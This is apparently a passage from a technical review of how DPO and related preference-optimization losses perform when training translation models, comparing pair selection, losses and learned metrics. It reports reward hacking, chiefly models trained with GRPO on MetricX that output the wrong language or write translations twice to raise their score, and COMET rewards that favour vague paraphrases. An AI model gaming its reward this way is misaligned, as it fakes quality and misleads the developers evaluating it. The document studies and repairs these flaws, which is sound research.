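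Some evidence suggests avoiding pairs whose outputs are very close in quality. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs, each with a different gap in score between the paired outputs. The table averages the three measures reported for each benchmark.

| Gap in score | SysBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 65.7 | 68.9 |
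| 2 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 63.4 | 67.0 |

The paper attributes this to errors in the scores, which language models assigned. A small error is more likely to reverse the order of a pair when its scores are close. If so, pairs with small score gaps do badly because more of their labels are wrong, which is a different problem from the two outputs having similar hidden states.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that small gaps worked poorly. The best dispreferred response had a reward about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt, and the response with the lowest reward was a worse choice. Given a suitable dispreferred response, choosing a preferred response with a higher reward always helped. However, none of the pairings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

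This limit matters only for developers who generate many responses per prompt. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five responses is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 100 is 2.5 below. Pairing the best of five with the worst, as in some of the SimPO experiments, is therefore unlikely to exceed the limit.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) approaches the question mathematically. It notes that some researchers recommend strong contrasts and others minimal differences, and asks instead which distribution the dispreferred responses should come from. If the preferred responses come from the reference model, DPO reaches a chosen target model when the probability of drawing y as the dispreferred response is proportional to

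p_ref(y | x) · (p_ref(y | x) / p_target(y | x))^β

With β at 0.1, this distribution is very close to the reference model. A response that the target model would produce 100 times less often gets only 1.6 times its usual weight. The formula can't be used directly, because nobody knows the target model in advance. But it suggests that most dispreferred responses should be ordinary outputs of the model, with a slight tilt toward bad ones.

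*DCRM* (2025) argues that a larger gap between two responses isn't always better, because they often differ in features that don't matter for the task. An ideal pair might then differ a lot in quality and little in everything else. A stronger model can create such pairs by revising the dispreferred response. These pairs could have high CHES scores but won't necessarily, since edit distance predicted displacement poorly in Razin and colleagues' tests.

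There is probably no single best distance between the preferred and dispreferred responses. The evidence favors pairs with a clear gap in quality, a dispreferred response that the model might plausibly write, and hidden states that aren't too similar. None of these experiments varied the quality gap and the CHES score independently, so they don't show whether small gaps do harm because the labels are wrong or because the hidden states are too similar.

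### What carries over, and what it costs

The idea behind the fear candidate carries over best to preference optimization. The dispreferred response should be a mistake the model is likely to make, and sampling several responses from the model is an easy way to find one. The case for the hope candidate is weaker, because the preferred response doesn't have to come from the model being trained. Razin and colleagues got good results with human-labeled pairs of responses from a range of other models.

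Fresh pairs are also worth having, but they take more work to produce than fresh translation candidates did, because a person or a judge model has to compare the new responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes an easier compromise, in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with existing data.

Frequent updates also give training more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes. A developer with an unreliable judge may do better with a single batch of on-policy pairs, checked by hand where possible, than with fully online training.

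## Preference optimization applied to translation itself

Since 2023, researchers have used DPO and related methods to train language models to translate, so we can see how these losses perform on the task where sequence-level training was studied earlier. Differences between translation and chat can't explain failures there. Failures are also easier to spot because the test sets include human reference translations. If a model starts to repeat itself or add material, its BLEU score drops even if a learned metric doesn't detect the problem.

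### Learning from the model's own rankings

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used DPO to get the benefit of a slow translation method at normal speed. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system samples a set H of translations of one sentence and picks the one most similar, on average, to the whole set:

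score(y) = (1/|H|) · Σ u(y′, y)

The sum runs over the translations y′ in H, and u measures similarity. Suppose the samples are "The committee will publish its report on Monday", the same sentence with "release" instead of "publish", and "The committee reported on Monday". If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the third has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.5 to the second, their average similarities to the other samples are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55, so MBR decoding picks the first. With 32 samples, it needs about 1,000 comparisons per sentence.

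Yang and colleagues ranked 8 to 32 samples per sentence this way, with BLEURT as the similarity measure, and ran DPO on pairs from the ranking. They used no human translations. One of their models was BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. On Chinese-English news, DPO raised its BLEURT score with ordinary beam search from 60.3 to 63.9. Without DPO, MBR decoding with 32 samples raised the score to 63.4. DPO also raised BLEU from 16.4 to 18.0, whereas MBR decoding lowered it to 14.3.

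The choice of pairs mattered mainly when the two translations were close in rank. Pairing the best sample with the worst gave BLEURT scores of 63.3 to 63.9. Pairing each sample with the one ranked just below it gave 62.5 with 8 samples and only 60.4 with 32. Neighbors in a ranking of 32 have nearly equal scores, so many of the labels are probably noise. The paired translations may also be similar enough to cause displacement, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

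The results depended heavily on β, as the table shows for Chinese-English.

| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

A small β lets the model move further from the reference model. Yang and colleagues noticed that small values led to repetitive output but didn't count how often. BLEURT, the metric that had once rewarded a stock hotel review, gave these models its highest scores. The loss probably let the model drift into repetition, and BLEURT failed to detect it. DPO trained on fixed pairs, so the model couldn't have arrived at repetitive text by searching for high BLEURT scores.

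In one case, DPO made translations too long even with a β of 0.7. It lowered the French-English BLEU score of a supervised fine-tuned BLOOMZ-mt model from 44.2 to 27.3, which the researchers attribute to over-generation. The model's BLEURT score fell by only half a point. The researchers take the growing margins as a sign that the preferred translations became more probable, but margins alone can't show this, and the researchers don't report how those probabilities changed.

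### Drawing new pairs as the model changes

Direct Quality Optimization (DQO) replaces the preference pairs with new ones during training. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wübker and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a 500-million-parameter model that translates English into 30 languages. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote 65 translations of each of 8,000 sentences, and CometKiwi scored them. The best became the preferred translation, and a random one with a clearly lower score became the dispreferred translation. The model then trained on these pairs using ordinary DPO, with a β of 0.5 and no likelihood term.

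Average BLEU on one test set rose from 34.2 to 35.3, and all three learned metrics improved for every language. BLEU fell only for Hindi, by 0.4 points. Training used five of the target languages, but the other 25 improved about as much. Human evaluators also found fewer errors.

These gains came even though DQO moved the model's output further from its original training data, which was largely human translations. A model can therefore translate better while assigning lower probability to human translations, especially when much of that text came from automatically matched web pages and contains mistakes.

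Uhlig and colleagues also replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations, keeping everything else the same. That version did badly, mainly because it broke down in French, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, although Chinese was one of the five training languages. They couldn't explain why. So likelihood training on good samples isn't always the safer choice.

### Contrastive preference optimization

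Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, started from the observation that human references are sometimes worse than a good model's output. For translations into English, one large learned metric scored the output of their starting model, ALMA-13B, above the reference 73% of the time, and another did so 60% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the references would also train the model to reproduce the references' omissions.

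Their method, CPO, drops DPO's reference model and adds a likelihood term:

L = −log σ( β · log p(y⁺ | x) − β · log p(y⁻ | x) ) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The preference data covered about 20,000 source sentences, each with a human reference, a GPT-4 translation and one from ALMA-13B. Two learned metrics scored all three, and the best became the preferred translation and the worst the dispreferred one. Even the worst was usually a decent translation. Replacing it with a copy of the preferred translation, damaged by deleting and swapping words, cut the gain from training by more than 80% for translation from English. This fits the earlier evidence that a dispreferred output should be a mistake the model might make.

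The table gives averages over five languages. KIWI-XXL is a large version of CometKiwi and one of the metrics that chose the pairs.

| Training | From English: KIWI-XXL | BLEU | Into English: KIWI-XXL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.7 | 31.9 | 81.5 | 35.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred translations | 82.4 | 30.9 | 82.0 | 36.5 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 30.9 | 81.4 | 35.3 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 84.7 | – | 82.4 | – |
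| CPO | 85.7 | 27.0 | 82.4 | 35.5 |

DPO made the model slightly worse without the likelihood term and improved it with the term. CPO also did worse without its likelihood term. Neither fine-tuning nor DPO alone helped much with translation from English, so combining them seems to matter here, as it did for Pang and colleagues on school math.

CPO lowered the model's BLEU score for translations from English by almost 5 points. Xu and colleagues think BLEU is a poor measure of strong models, and a human evaluation partly supports them. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese-to-English translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 with CPO, although BLEU for that language pair had fallen by 2.2 points. But the biggest BLEU losses were in translations from English, which the evaluation didn't cover.

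### When the human translation always wins

*X-ALMA* (Xu, Murray and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model for 50 languages, showed the same pattern in a much more extreme form. The preferred translation was usually the human reference, and the dispreferred one was always the model's own. For widely used languages, the researchers added pairs in which GPT-4o's revision beat the model's translation. The table shows results from English into Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Georgian, Korean and Chinese.

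| Training | BLEU | COMET | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| SimPO with likelihood term | 23.3 | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 |
| ARPO, their own method | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 |

The model was trained to prefer human translations to its own. Plain DPO and SimPO made it collapse. The likelihood term prevented the collapse, but the model's translations still became less similar to human ones, with BLEU falling by about 3 points while COMET hardly changed.

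Xu and colleagues call this over-rejection. Two translations of a sentence often differ by only a few words, so lowering the probability of the dispreferred one also lowers the probability of much of the preferred one and drives the model away from the preferred translation's style. This explanation resembles likelihood displacement, but the evidence for it is mostly BLEU scores and example translations, not measured probabilities.

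It also leaves out the effect of using references. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing where the candidates came from, using ALMA-13B, CPO and the same three sources as the original CPO experiments. The table gives results for translation from English. The chrF score is similar to BLEU but counts shared sequences of characters.

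| Training | xCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.9 | 49.5 |
| CPO, candidates from all three sources | 92.8 | 47.7 |
| CPO, no human references | 92.4 | 50.7 |
| CPO, only the model's own translations | 92.7 | 49.0 |
| CPO, human reference always preferred | 87.0 | 39.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the same references | 92.4 | 50.1 |

Removing the references turned the fall in chrF into a rise but made the gain in xCOMET smaller. Always preferring the reference did serious damage, even with CPO's likelihood term. Bad labels can't easily explain this, because the data included only sentences where xCOMET scored the reference above the rejected translation. Fine-tuning on the references helped, so they weren't bad training text either. The harm came from contrasting them with text from language models.

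They also chose pairs by chrF itself. The reference always scores highest, because chrF measures similarity to it. Training on these pairs lowered chrF from 49.5 to 42.5, and leaving out the references raised it to 51.1. Edunov and colleagues had found similar problems with human references in 2017.

Because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a model only on its own translations, they could also vary the quality of each translation in a pair. Results were best when the preferred translations scored about 5% above the model's usual xCOMET score and the dispreferred ones about 10% below it. But the nine combinations they tried differed by less than a point, so the exact gap seems much less important than the source of the candidates.

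### How the adaptive penalty works

ARPO, X-ALMA's remedy, multiplies the dispreferred term in CPO's loss by a factor τ, which is small when the model gives the two translations similar average log-probabilities:

τ = min( exp(1.5 · z) − 1, 1 ), where z = | log p(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log p(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻| |

τ is 0.16 when z is 0.1 and reaches 1 when z is about 0.46. For larger values of z, the loss is the same as CPO's.

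If two 20-token translations have log-probabilities of −20 for the preferred one and −18 for the other, z is 0.1. With β at 0.1, CPO's preference term pushes the preferred translation up and the other down with equal weights of 0.55β. If we treat τ as a constant, ARPO's weights are 0.85β for the preferred translation and 0.14β for the other. For such pairs, ARPO is close to likelihood training on the preferred translation.

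ARPO was the only method in the comparison that raised BLEU, and it also had the highest COMET and xCOMET scores. But z is a rough measure of similarity, because two translations with quite different wording can have the same average log-probability. The experiments also don't show whether ARPO would still have an advantage if the pairs contained no human references.

### Preferring something worse than the model's own output

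Companies often have years of post-edits, which are translators' corrections to the output of a system the company no longer uses. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, wanted to use such corrections from Amazon to train a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. They treated the corrected version as the preferred translation and the old system's output as the dispreferred one. But the new model's own translations were often better than both, and the corrections were useful mainly for style and punctuation.

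Their loss, StalePO, tries to learn from the difference without copying either translation. If R⁺ and R⁻ are the rewards of the two translations and y_b is the new model's own translation, the loss is

L = σ(R⁺) − σ(R⁺ − R⁻) + λ · max(0, log p_ref(y_b | x) − log p(y_b | x))

At the start, when both rewards are 0, the first two terms lower the probability of the dispreferred translation but don't change that of the preferred one, because their effects on R⁺ cancel. Once a gap opens between the rewards, these terms start to lower the probability of the preferred translation too. The last term raises the probability of the model's own translation whenever it falls below its starting value.

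The rewards are the same as DPO's, plus a term that compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the reference model's at each position. This comparison includes tokens that appear in neither translation.

For English-Hindi, the main measure was the share of text segments that passed all seven of a judge model's quality checks. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Training | Change |
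|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the corrections | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 |
| Anchor only | −0.2 |
| Next-token comparison only | +0.5 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three) | +14.9 |

Professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points. The share of segments passing the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the judge and 3.5 according to the translators, so some of the changes that improved style also made the translations less faithful to the meaning. English-Turkish, where the researchers hadn't selected corrections for style, gained only 4.6 points. The researchers say all three parts are necessary, but two of them gave half the gain without the third.

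The anchor works much like a likelihood term on trusted text from outside the preference pair. Dhaipule and colleagues could trust the model's own translations because the model was already better than the system that produced the data.

### Rewards from a learned metric alone

Reinforcement learning on a learned metric doesn't need fixed preference pairs or human references, but it gives the model many chances to exploit the metric. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter translation model with GRPO, where the only reward was a MetricX score based on the source and the translation. Training raised the share of output in the wrong language from 8% to 92%.

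MetricX measures whether two texts agree in meaning but cannot reliably tell which language the user asked for, so it can give a high score to an English paraphrase of an English source. A much smaller model learned to exploit another flaw by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference translation as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as the reference.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. They first gave the lowest possible score to any output in the wrong language, then added a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match up. The table gives average results. The BLEU scores are for translation from seven selected languages into all the others.

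| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8% | 83 | 15.7 |
| MetricX | 92% | 40 | 1.5 |
| MetricX and language check | 4% | 79 | 12.4 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4% | 65 | 18.1 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – |

The language check fixed the most obvious failure but left BLEU below its starting point, because the model still added material. Matching words brought the length close to that of the references. The 40-token average under MetricX alone isn't necessarily another case of the length bias of learned metrics, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

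A metric that uses the reference can fail too. In *Translation with Thought* (July 2026), Ye, Fu and colleagues used GRPO to train models that reason before they translate. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only measure of quality in the reward, that score rose while BLEU fell rapidly. COMET compares the translation with a reference, but it still gave good scores to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Adding BLEU to the reward made both scores rise.

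### Loss, data or score

These failures don't all have the same cause. The table sorts them by what seems to have gone wrong.

| Failure | What helped | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition under DPO with a small β | A larger β | Loss, with BLEURT hiding the damage |
| Collapse under DPO and SimPO in X-ALMA | A likelihood term | Loss and data together |
| Lower chrF under CPO | Removing human references | Mostly data |
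| No gain from old corrections | An anchor and a downward push | Data, although a new loss helped |
| Output in the wrong language | A language check | Score |
| Falling BLEU under a COMET reward | Adding BLEU to the reward | Score |

The overlong French-English translations are hard to classify. The rankings behind them carried little information, since MBR decoding barely improved that model, but nobody tested a fix.

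Plain DPO improved translation in two of these projects, did almost nothing in two others and destroyed the model in X-ALMA. So even on a single task, the form of the loss makes failure possible but not certain, which supports only the weaker version of the historical argument.

The history was most useful as a guide to choosing training data. The 2017 warning about human references and the advice to use the model's own best output both applied to later losses. DQO's success also supports the old preference for fresh candidates, but DQO differs from X-ALMA in the model, the pairs and β, so we can't credit that success to fresh candidates alone.

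### What translation can't test

A fall in BLEU exposed many of these problems in translation, but open-ended answers have no reference and so no direct equivalent of that check. Even the repairs to MetricX required knowing the right language and having a source text whose words the translation should cover. A request for advice has neither, and a judge model might well fail to detect a drift that would be obvious in a translation.

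Translation also has fewer fluent but wrong outputs than chat does, and these outputs can gain the probability that others lose during DPO training. Settings that make DPO safe for translation may therefore not be safe for a chatbot.

The reasoning that Ye and colleagues' models wrote before translating is the closest thing here to an open-ended test. When reinforcement learning started from a model that hadn't been trained on examples of such reasoning, the reasoning collapsed into a few stock sentences. For Chinese-English, three templates made up 73% of it. The reward didn't compare the reasoning with any reference, and translation quality kept improving. The collapse may have been harmless if the model didn't need the reasoning to translate well, but in a chatbot the text without a reference is the answer itself.
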